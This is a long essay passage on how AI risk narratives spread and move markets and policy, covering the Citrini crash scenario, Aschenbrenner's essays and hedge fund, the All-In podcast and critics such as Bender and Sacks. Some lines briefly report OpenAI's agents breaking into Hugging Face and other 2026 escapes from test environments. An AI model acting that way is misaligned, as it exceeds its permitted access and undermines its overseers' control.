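Here c measures how easily the story passes between people, r how quickly they lose interest in repeating it, and S the share who haven't heard it. The number of people spreading the story grows as long as cS is greater than r. If c is 0.5, r is 0.2 and the story starts with a few people, the number spreading it grows until only 40% haven't heard it, then falls. The story eventually reaches about 89% of people. If people lose interest twice as fast, it reaches only about 37%.

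The equations don't account for whether a story is true or what people do after hearing it. Someone who repeats a story to mock it spreads it as effectively as a believer does. The Cato review adds that nobody knows why a particular story goes viral. Researchers can estimate c after a story has spread, but that does little to help them predict the next one. Losses can also help gloomy stories spread, because people who have just lost money may be more willing to listen to them.

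### What a fall in prices can show

Suppose a frightening AI scenario is published on a Sunday and a software company's shares fall 4% on Monday. If the shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market fell 1%, then the market accounts for 1.2 points of the fall and leaves 2.8 unexplained. But the shares also move for other reasons unrelated to the market. If those moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, an unexplained fall at least this large would happen on about one trading day in twelve even without the scenario.

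Economists call this method an event study. It works best when they can combine many similar events, but a single essay provides only one. It underestimates a story's effect if it moved the whole market, because subtracting the market's fall removes part of that effect.

A larger fall would be harder to attribute to chance, but other news could still have caused it. The fall also would not show that investors believed the story. A trader who thinks a scenario is nonsense may sell because other people look frightened, then buy the shares back for less.

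A story's details allow a better test of its influence on investors, as they do with policy. If a scenario names one delivery company but not a close competitor, and only the named company's share price falls, the story is much more likely to be the cause.

### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

News reports linked one AI scenario to falling shares almost immediately. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which it wrote after brainstorming with Alap Shah. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), as the text itself is headed, takes the form of a memo from 30 June 2028. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The AI in this story never escapes or disobeys anyone. The trouble comes from how well it works:

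1. By late 2025, AI coding tools are good enough for companies to threaten to build their own software. One customer uses the threat to get a 30% discount.
2. Companies replace office staff with AI. ServiceNow, which charges for each user, loses income when its customers cut jobs, so it cuts jobs too and spends the savings on AI.
3. AI agents start shopping for people. They have no loyalty to an app and avoid card fees, which hurts DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express.
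4. Office workers who have lost their jobs spend less. Software companies default on their loans, lenders begin to doubt even good mortgages, and the market crashes in November 2027.

The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but that is easy to forget because the rest uses real companies, their stock symbols and invented Bloomberg headlines from 2026 and 2027.

On Monday, the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026), posted 29 minutes after the market closed, called the scenario the main reason. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also said the scenario had caused shares in large technology and financial firms to tumble. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that a "self-published work of fiction"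 had partly caused a market fall, perhaps for the first time.

The evidence supports little more than the claim that the scenario contributed to the fall in share prices. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) quoted a portfolio strategist who said the piece had "struck a nerve", and some of its readers could sell the shares it named. But by Tuesday, the S&P 500's software and services index was down more than 30% since October, and the scenario had been public for only one day of American trading, so it can't have caused most of that fall. Investors were also nervous about tariffs that Monday, according to Fintool (2026), a financial site whose report carried the byline of an AI agent.

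Other gloomy essays also appeared in the same month as the scenario. Fortune (2026) reported 85 million views for one by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Reuters mentioned another, by the head of a financial software group. Even if such essays did push prices down, it would be hard to say which ones were responsible. The losses were also limited to certain kinds of company, and world share prices as a whole were still close to record highs.

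### Is the scenario good economics?

The story depends on a loop that Citrini says has "no natural brake". AI improves, companies lay people off, those people spend less, and companies under pressure buy more AI. In a normal recession, companies invest less as demand falls, but Citrini argues that they would keep buying AI because it replaces an existing cost. In its example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million.

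Those numbers also show a weakness in the argument. The workers have lost $30 million. AI suppliers have gained $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to the company's owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. Total spending falls only if the people who receive the money spend less of it than the workers would have. Citrini jokes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, but the machines don't own the money. Wealthy shareholders tend to save more than employees, so demand could weaken, and debt defaults could weaken it further. But the loop alone isn't enough to cause a collapse, and governments could step in.

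Citrini addresses the usual reply that technology creates new jobs. It accepts that cash machines led banks to open more branches and hire more tellers, but argues that AI will be able to do the new jobs too. Whether that is right depends on how capable and cheap AI becomes, which no one can determine from economic history.

The replies came mostly from people in finance. Fortune (2026) reported that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had used current economic data to dispute the scenario. The economist Ed Yardeni told Reuters that AI was making workers more productive, not extinct. Nick Ferres, an investment manager, said he would take the scenario "seriously, not literally" and agreed with critics that it underrated the economy's ability to adapt. Data from February 2026 can show that no crisis had begun by then, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028, and the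 scenario starts with record profits and a booming market.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay series "Situational Awareness" had a slower and clearer effect, because he launched an investment fund alongside it in 2024 to act on it. OpenAI had fired him that April. He says he was fired for showing a safety document to outside experts, which OpenAI regarded as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

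Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it treats as AI able to do an AI researcher's job, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. It measures progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power used to train the best models had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Better algorithms, which get more out of each computer, added about the same again. Together they make "effective compute" grow tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years.

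Aschenbrenner expected more, about 100,000-fold, which requires one of the two trends to speed up. He thought a $100 billion computing cluster by the end of 2027 was plausible, and it would make up most of the difference. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for giving models tools and letting them work as agents, but did not measure these on the same scale.

The argument is weaker when it moves from computing power to ability. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a clever high school student, and expects another jump of the same size. The comparison makes that jump seem natural because high school students go on to become graduates and researchers, but models don't gain abilities in the order people do. GPT-4 could pass school exams while failing at tasks a child finds easy, as Aschenbrenner partly admits. He also warns that companies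 were running out of internet text to train on, which could have stopped the trend.

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, compares the future of AI development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. American officials were slow to react then too. After Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would similarly recognize AI's importance and take charge of it by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a "voluntary" merger of the leading companies.

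*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most military technologies are unlike the atomic bomb. If AI is an ingredient in thousands of products, a government can keep its own weapons secret without controlling the whole industry. The Manhattan Project comparison still reached official documents. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. As with Sanders's bill, the comparison is too common to trace to one author.

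### From essay to hedge fund

The essays were partly an argument about prices from the start. Aschenbrenner's announcement of the series, *Situational Awareness*, began, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." If that was true, shares in companies that supply AI were too cheap. In the chapter on the Manhattan Project, he recalls seeing the pandemic coming in early 2020, when all he could do was "buy masks and short the market". Shumer also compared AI to the early pandemic, two years after the essays. Readers who accept the comparison will think they can see something others can't yet, which gives investors among them a reason to trade straight away.

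Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, reported that the fund, also called Situational Awareness, had $1.5 billion by that October. Its investments followed from the forecast, since bigger computing clusters need more electricity. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, describes the fund's bets on power companies and on Bitcoin miners, which already have sites with large power connections. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* later reported gains of more than 1,000% since launch.

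Other people began to follow the fund without needing to read the essays. ForkLog's *Aschenbrenner’s picks and shovels* describes traders waiting in May 2026 for the quarterly filing that would reveal its holdings. Aschenbrenner had become an opinion leader who conveyed his views through his trades. Copying an investor's trades can also make a forecast look better than it is, because the copiers' buying pushes up the share price.

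The fund ran into trouble in July 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that it had grown to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own. An investor who borrows three dollars for each of their own loses 80% of their own money if the shares fall 20%. Some of the fund's favourite shares fell 30%, as traders worried that spending on AI wasn't producing clear returns. Rivals worked out what the fund owned and bet against it, and its lenders demanded more collateral. It survived by selling most of its public shares to Citadel for more than 10% below their market price. Ken Griffin owns both Citadel and the firm that had answered Citrini.

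The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. This implies it had multiplied its money by about 5.4 in the first half of the year. Someone who invested in January nearly doubled their money, while someone who invested at the end of June lost almost two thirds of it, even though both were betting on the same forecast. Neither result is strong evidence about whether AGI is close. The fund gained because shares in chip and power companies rose, and it lost so much because it had invested with borrowed money when prices fell for a month.

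Hedgeweek's figures leave out October, when AI shares fell again. That fall doesn't confirm Citrini's scenario, even though the scenario has the market peaking the same month. The real fall came from doubts about valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure, whereas in the scenario AI companies keep booming while the rest of the economy suffers.

Aschenbrenner has not become more cautious about the technology. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, describes a letter of more than 160 pages that he sent to investors on 24 November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), gives more of the letter's figures. Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of more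 than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. They could reach that level if, for example, 50,000 businesses each spent $20 million on Claude. Professional investors generally expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $120–200 billion.

According to 凤凰网, the letter discloses that Aschenbrenner assumed the automation curve and did not fit it to data, so the precise months rest on his judgment. Elon Musk commented that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and that timing an investment was extremely important. Preparing for superintelligence two years early wastes some of an official's effort, but an investor who borrows to bet on it that early may have nothing left when it arrives.

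### What investors leave out

The essays and the fund are both based on an expectation of very fast progress, but the essays also contain many warnings. *The Project* says that no startup can handle superintelligence, that China could easily steal it and that competition may push companies to race ahead without solving the safety problems. It describes a scenario in which officials consider delaying a training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous.

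Investors can easily act on the forecast that computing clusters will grow, by buying shares in companies that supply chips, memory and electricity. The warning is much harder to invest in, and a three-month delay would hurt many of those shares. Investors therefore have a reason to act on the forecast and ignore the warning, even if they believe both. Anthropic, one of the startups that Aschenbrenner's essays argue should not be in charge, became his fund's largest private holding. (He was also marrying the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.) The investment gives him a stake in a company that a government project would restrict, though it doesn't contradict the essays, in which he expected private companies to take part in such a project.

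The change of emphasis shows in a line that Dina quotes from the letter, where "existential risk" means a risk to the fund's survival: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

Officials can drop the warning too, as the commission's call to race to AGI suggests. Unlike an official, an investor gains directly when others believe the forecast. If more people expect huge demand for chips, the price of chip shares rises at once, whether or not the demand comes. A fund manager who makes a famous prediction may also attract clients and their fees. Aschenbrenner loses money when his bets fail, which gives him a reason to get things right that most commentators lack. But some of the fund's money belongs to his clients, and lenders supplied much of what it invested before July.

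### Investors who tell the story

Investors also make the material that officials hear. *All-In* is a podcast hosted by wealthy technology investors, one of whom, David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI. On 23 July 2025, the podcast co-hosted the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan as a live show called "Winning the AI Race". *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes Sacks on stage with his fellow hosts, presenting the plan he had helped to write. Sacks said, "The consequences of losing the race are unthinkable." Another host, David Friedberg, said that AI was not destroying jobs. The guests included JD Vance and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, whose companies would gain from the plan's support for new data centres.

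Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, had already spent six months preparing the plan, so the show can't have shaped it. Any influence came earlier, through Sacks himself. He said he had never expected to enter government until Trump appeared on the podcast, and he held a fundraiser for Trump in 2024. Sacks, an investor and podcast host, had become the official responsible for the policy, so there was no separate official to persuade.

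A year later, a different story spread among technology investors, that China was paying Americans to oppose data centres. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a June 2026 report on NPR's *Morning Edition*, traced its spread among wealthy believers. The fund manager Gavin Baker told the *All-In* podcast that it was starting to seem like there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah about twice the size of Manhattan, claimed to have found two "cells" there and alleged that millions of dollars of Chinese money were involved. One of the two groups was a small nonprofit whose tax documents showed income of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years. Both groups denied the claim.

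Reporters and researchers found little to support the theory. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese company for local governments in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. But the posts attracted little attention, and OpenAI said the debate predated them. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said, "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out secret payments, but thought the opponents were real people expressing their own opinions. His explanation is much more likely given polls in which about 7 in 10 Americans oppose a data centre near them.

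The theory suits people who have invested in AI because it presents a neighbour's objection to noise or electricity bills as a foreign attack. It appeals to the same fear of China that the industry's paid influencers use. Many of those spreading the theory had money in AI, though they may also have believed it. It reached Washington despite the lack of evidence. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". In June, Congressman Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, wrote to the director of the FBI and two of Trump's technology advisers to ask for a briefing on whether the government had seen any evidence of Chinese influence. One of the advisers was Sacks, who was still a regular host of the podcast where Baker had raised the idea.

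## How critics answer and reuse AI risk stories

Critics of AI risk stories often disagree with each other. The linguist Emily Bender thinks companies wildly oversell AI, while the investor David Sacks helped write the US government's plan to speed up its development. Both dismiss people who warn of catastrophe as "doomers". Critics say the stories advertise AI, are paid for by a few rich donors, persuade without giving an argument, or drive people to despair and violence. Even if all these criticisms are correct, the danger a story describes could still be real.

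### Do the warnings advertise AI?

Bender wrote *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype, with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. The book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the chance that AI kills us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data" and contrast them with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a thief.

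In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode from autumn 2025, Bender argued that boosters and doomers hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". Both present powerful AI as imminent and inevitable, and a warning that a product could kill everyone is also a claim that it is very powerful.

The best evidence for this comes from investors. Aschenbrenner's essays warned about superintelligence, and his fund profited from the forecast without acting on the warning. Risk stories can also help AI companies recruit. A critic who followed the careers link from the *AI 2027* film soon after its release found that three of the top five jobs were at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours replied that it lists only jobs it expects to help, and that it excludes jobs making AI more capable at the leading companies.

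The criticism describes executives' motives much better than campaigners'. People who ask the government to ban a product are unlikely to be advertising it. Hanna told KQED that *AI 2027*'s lead author "works at OpenAI", but that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in 2024, prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, although he sees a real risk of many people in the movement being "too cozy" with them.

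Bender and Hanna also ask why people who worry about humanity's future don't work on climate change. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they complain of "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that use more and more energy. That is a fair complaint about the companies, but campaigners for a pause also want to stop the rush to build larger models.

A warning that works as an advertisement may still be true. A carmaker that calls its car dangerously fast is boasting, but the car may well be dangerous.

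### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks's name for the safety movement adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's phrase for the alliance of the armed forces and arms makers, and implies that people are profiting from fear. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology and writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. She has mapped hundreds of groups and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. She calls the movement top-down, not grassroots.

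Her map helps readers judge how widely experts share a view. A person who meets the same warning in a video, a think tank's report and a newsletter may count three independent opinions when one donor paid for all three. On the AI Futures Project blog, a commenter who supported *AI 2027* called her research on funding "genuinely thorough" but rejected her conclusions. The same commenter complained that ordinary people have no obvious way to tell whom to trust. Even experts disagreed about how to check *AI 2027*. The economist Tyler Cowen thought its authors should have submitted it to a journal, while the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the public argument about it was the peer review.

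Sacks goes further and says the money turned Americans against AI. He cites a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in their economies, media and governments, so the gap can't show whether donors changed American opinion. If donors' money had caused the fear, we would expect people to worry most about extinction, yet it comes last among the public's concerns about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made much the same point to Fortune, saying that people worry about cheating, bias and jobs. He also said that a risk can't be dismissed just because rich people believe in it.

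Donors also spent much of the money persuading elite institutions rather than the public. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation at the time, told Fortune that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both AI's risks and benefits.

The movement has since gained allies whom Moskovitz probably wouldn't choose. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute listed Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among those who had endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy, although not all of them fear extinction. Sacks, meanwhile, has launched his own political action committee on AI.

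### Stories without arguments

Matt Reardon objects to the form of the *AI 2027* film, which he says makes no argument. The film shows a chain of events but gives viewers who doubt one of them little to check it against.

The film's makers chose a story partly because their channel was new, and they thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers already trusting them. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions need more trust than an argument that states its assumptions. The commenter is right about how viewers should judge an argument, since they can examine it without trusting the person who makes it, but in practice viewers may rely on trust as the makers expected.

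Another critic complained that the film gives the impression that most experts accept the scenario's assumptions. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those experts may be wrong, but viewers would judge the story differently if they knew about the disagreement.

The written scenario is easier to argue with because its authors published their calculations. They estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at human speed, and that AI would compress this into roughly a year. The AI Futures Project describes an objection from Steve Newman based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Research could go a hundred times faster only if no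 more than 1% of the work stayed at its old speed, and Newman expected at least one bottleneck larger than that.

The team endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that if AI is better than the best researchers at everything, no task has to wait for a human. Experiments would still need computing power, and Greenblatt accepted that this could be an important limit. Another critic, who writes as titotal, found faults in the model behind the scenario's dates. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he had changed the model in response, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of such forecasts in general. Reardon's criticism of the film is therefore fair, but it applies much less to the scenario.

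Critics also use jokes and individual stories, which persuade without argument. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna read out examples of hype and make fun of them. They have called language models "spicy autocomplete" and a "racist pile of linear algebra". Joking about a claim doesn't refute it, though. The arrest of Robert Williams is the kind of individual case that people remember better than statistics. The case is real and the book gives its sources, but one arrest can't show how often the software makes mistakes.

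### Despair and the attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a manifesto calling for AI executives and investors to be killed. A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

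This criticism doesn't depend on how most viewers react. If ten million people watch a film and one in a million decides to attack someone, that makes ten attackers. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone may come to see violence as self-defence. People who make these films and books have good reason to think about this risk when they choose their villains.

It is much less clear that the book led to this attack. A person who already hated AI companies might well seek out a book against them. In June, police were still trying to identify a woman who might have helped, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). New details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a July hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The book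 asks governments to stop superintelligence development by international agreement. An attack on one executive would do nothing to bring that about, and could make it harder.

People threaten AI companies for other reasons too. In April, the month of the attack, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. Ellis and colleagues link the rise in threats to general opposition to AI. Lehane's criticism would also apply to his own chief executive, Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

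Despair is harder to see than violence and probably more common. One viewer of the *AI 2027* film came away feeling that nothing could be done. Another had avoided the scenario to protect their mental health, but said the presenter's manner helped them get through it. How hard a warning is to bear can evidently depend on who delivers it.

### How "stochastic parrot" became an insult

Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They argued that a language model combines pieces of text based on how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. The paper also covered large models' energy use, the prejudices in their training data and the risk that people would read fluent text as if someone meant it.

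Bender told KQED that she had worried about people reading machine-written text without knowing it, and hadn't expected them to read it happily when they did know. People first used her phrase "stochastic parrot" to refer to the paper, then as shorthand for the claim that language models only predict the next word. Finally, people took it as an insult, which surprised her because only something with feelings can be insulted. In December 2022, Altman tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". By then people were arguing about whether machines resemble people and no longer discussing the paper's points about energy and data.

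Some teachers use the phrase to make students more careful with chatbots. AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025) describes a project that charted metaphors by how human they make AI sound and what kind of thinking they encourage. The researchers concluded that "helper" makes people less likely to check an answer and "parrot" makes them more critical. But they based this on their own experiences and didn't test it on students.

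The slogan no longer accurately describes what AI can do. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, which nobody would expect from a machine that merely repeats things. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so models learn only partly by imitating text. *"The AI Con" Con*, a review of Bender and Hanna's book, says the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020.

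Progress in mathematics doesn't settle the paper's claim about meaning, because a proof can be correct whether or not the system that wrote it understands anything. The claim also offers little reassurance about safety. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage didn't depend on whether they understood what they were doing. Progress in mathematics also doesn't address the paper's concerns about prejudice and energy.

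### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world over decades and that people can stay in control of it. They count even important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people reorganising their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to change their layout and how they organised work. Similarly, they argue, a sudden advance in what AI can do in a laboratory need not cause sudden economic change. They want governments to make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse, and they oppose restricting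 powerful AI to a few trusted organisations.

The slogan "normal technology" sounds like a claim that AI is nothing special. It leaves out the idea that AI could change as much as electricity did, and the condition that people keep working to control it. The authors' view is closer to their opponents' than the slogan suggests. In November 2025, they and members of the *AI 2027* team published a list of points on which they agreed, including that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether such AI was likely to arrive soon.

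Recent evidence supports part of the essay. The layoffs that companies attribute to AI are still few relative to the American workforce, and coding agents have sped up AI research less than *AI 2027* predicted. But programmers adopted those agents within months, much faster than factories adopted electric motors. The claim about control looks weaker after the break-ins of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that keeping software inside a test environment is an ordinary engineering problem. That reply would be more convincing if such incidents stopped as the companies' systems improved.

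### What a failed prediction refutes

In August 2025, Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) explains that he meant the fear that a single AI model would come to dominate. He pointed out that five large American companies were competing closely, though he said this could change. He had a point, since *AI 2027* also predicted that the leading company would be further ahead than it was. But close competition doesn't make AI safe, and many of the people Sacks was criticising think rivalry will make companies careless. His post also came well before any of the drastic events in *AI 2027* were due, so it was too early to tell whether they would happen.

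Other critics treat the scenario as a deadline. A sceptic told Kokotajlo on his blog that he had "told everyone there's a year left", or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, because the team had said all along that it didn't know the year. The sceptic replied that many people were highly confident in 2027, and suggested that the team show its changing forecast on the front page.

A missed date should change the overall risk only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will eventually match the best human experts, including a 21% chance that it will do so by the end of 2027. The forecaster also thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it came. The total risk is then 18%. If 2027 ends without such AI, the chance that it ever arrives falls to 87%, because the forecaster had assigned 69 of the remaining 79 percentage points to later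 dates. The total risk falls to about 17.5%.

The fall would be larger if the delay revealed a lasting obstacle to AI progress, or if researchers used the extra years to make AI safer. Halving the 20% would halve the risk. Critics could better challenge the warning itself by testing its reasoning, for example by checking whether more capable systems keep accepting correction when they have a reason to resist it.

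Critics also tell frightening stories about the future. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's warning that pessimism about AI could cause the United States to lose the race. People who use that story should have to say when the race ends and how likely the country is to lose it, just as they ask forecasters to say when disaster will come.

### Uncertainty, money and mistakes

Both sides have handled some of these matters well and others badly.

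| | People who warn about AI | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The *AI 2027* team publishes ranges of dates but put one year in the title | Sacks allowed that the race could change. The cover of *The AI Con* gives "definitely not" as the answer to whether computers will soon be better than humans at everything |
| Funding | The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support. Rational Animations thanked ControlAI but did not mention its leader's part in the script | Influencers for Build American AI labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser |
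| Mistakes | The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions and changed its model, but took almost eight months to explain the year in the title | KQED's transcript prints Hanna's mistake about Kokotajlo's job without a correction |

The critics in the table belong to different camps. Bender and Hanna oppose the companies that benefit from Build American AI's campaign, and we can't judge their honesty by the campaign's undisclosed payments. People on the safety side also differ. The *AI 2027* team's openness about its errors does not excuse Drew Spartz's "murder" title.

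Mistakes are easier to find in a forecast that gives a date and a probability. A claim that something will "definitely not" happen soon is hard to grade unless "soon" is defined, so a sceptic who avoids dates may look more reliable than a forecaster who gives them. Some sceptics' predictions can be checked, however. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu, a blogger who writes about software, grades those of Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry. Luu first discloses that he had found in 2022 that well-known futurists were generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning, but had also argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI could replace.
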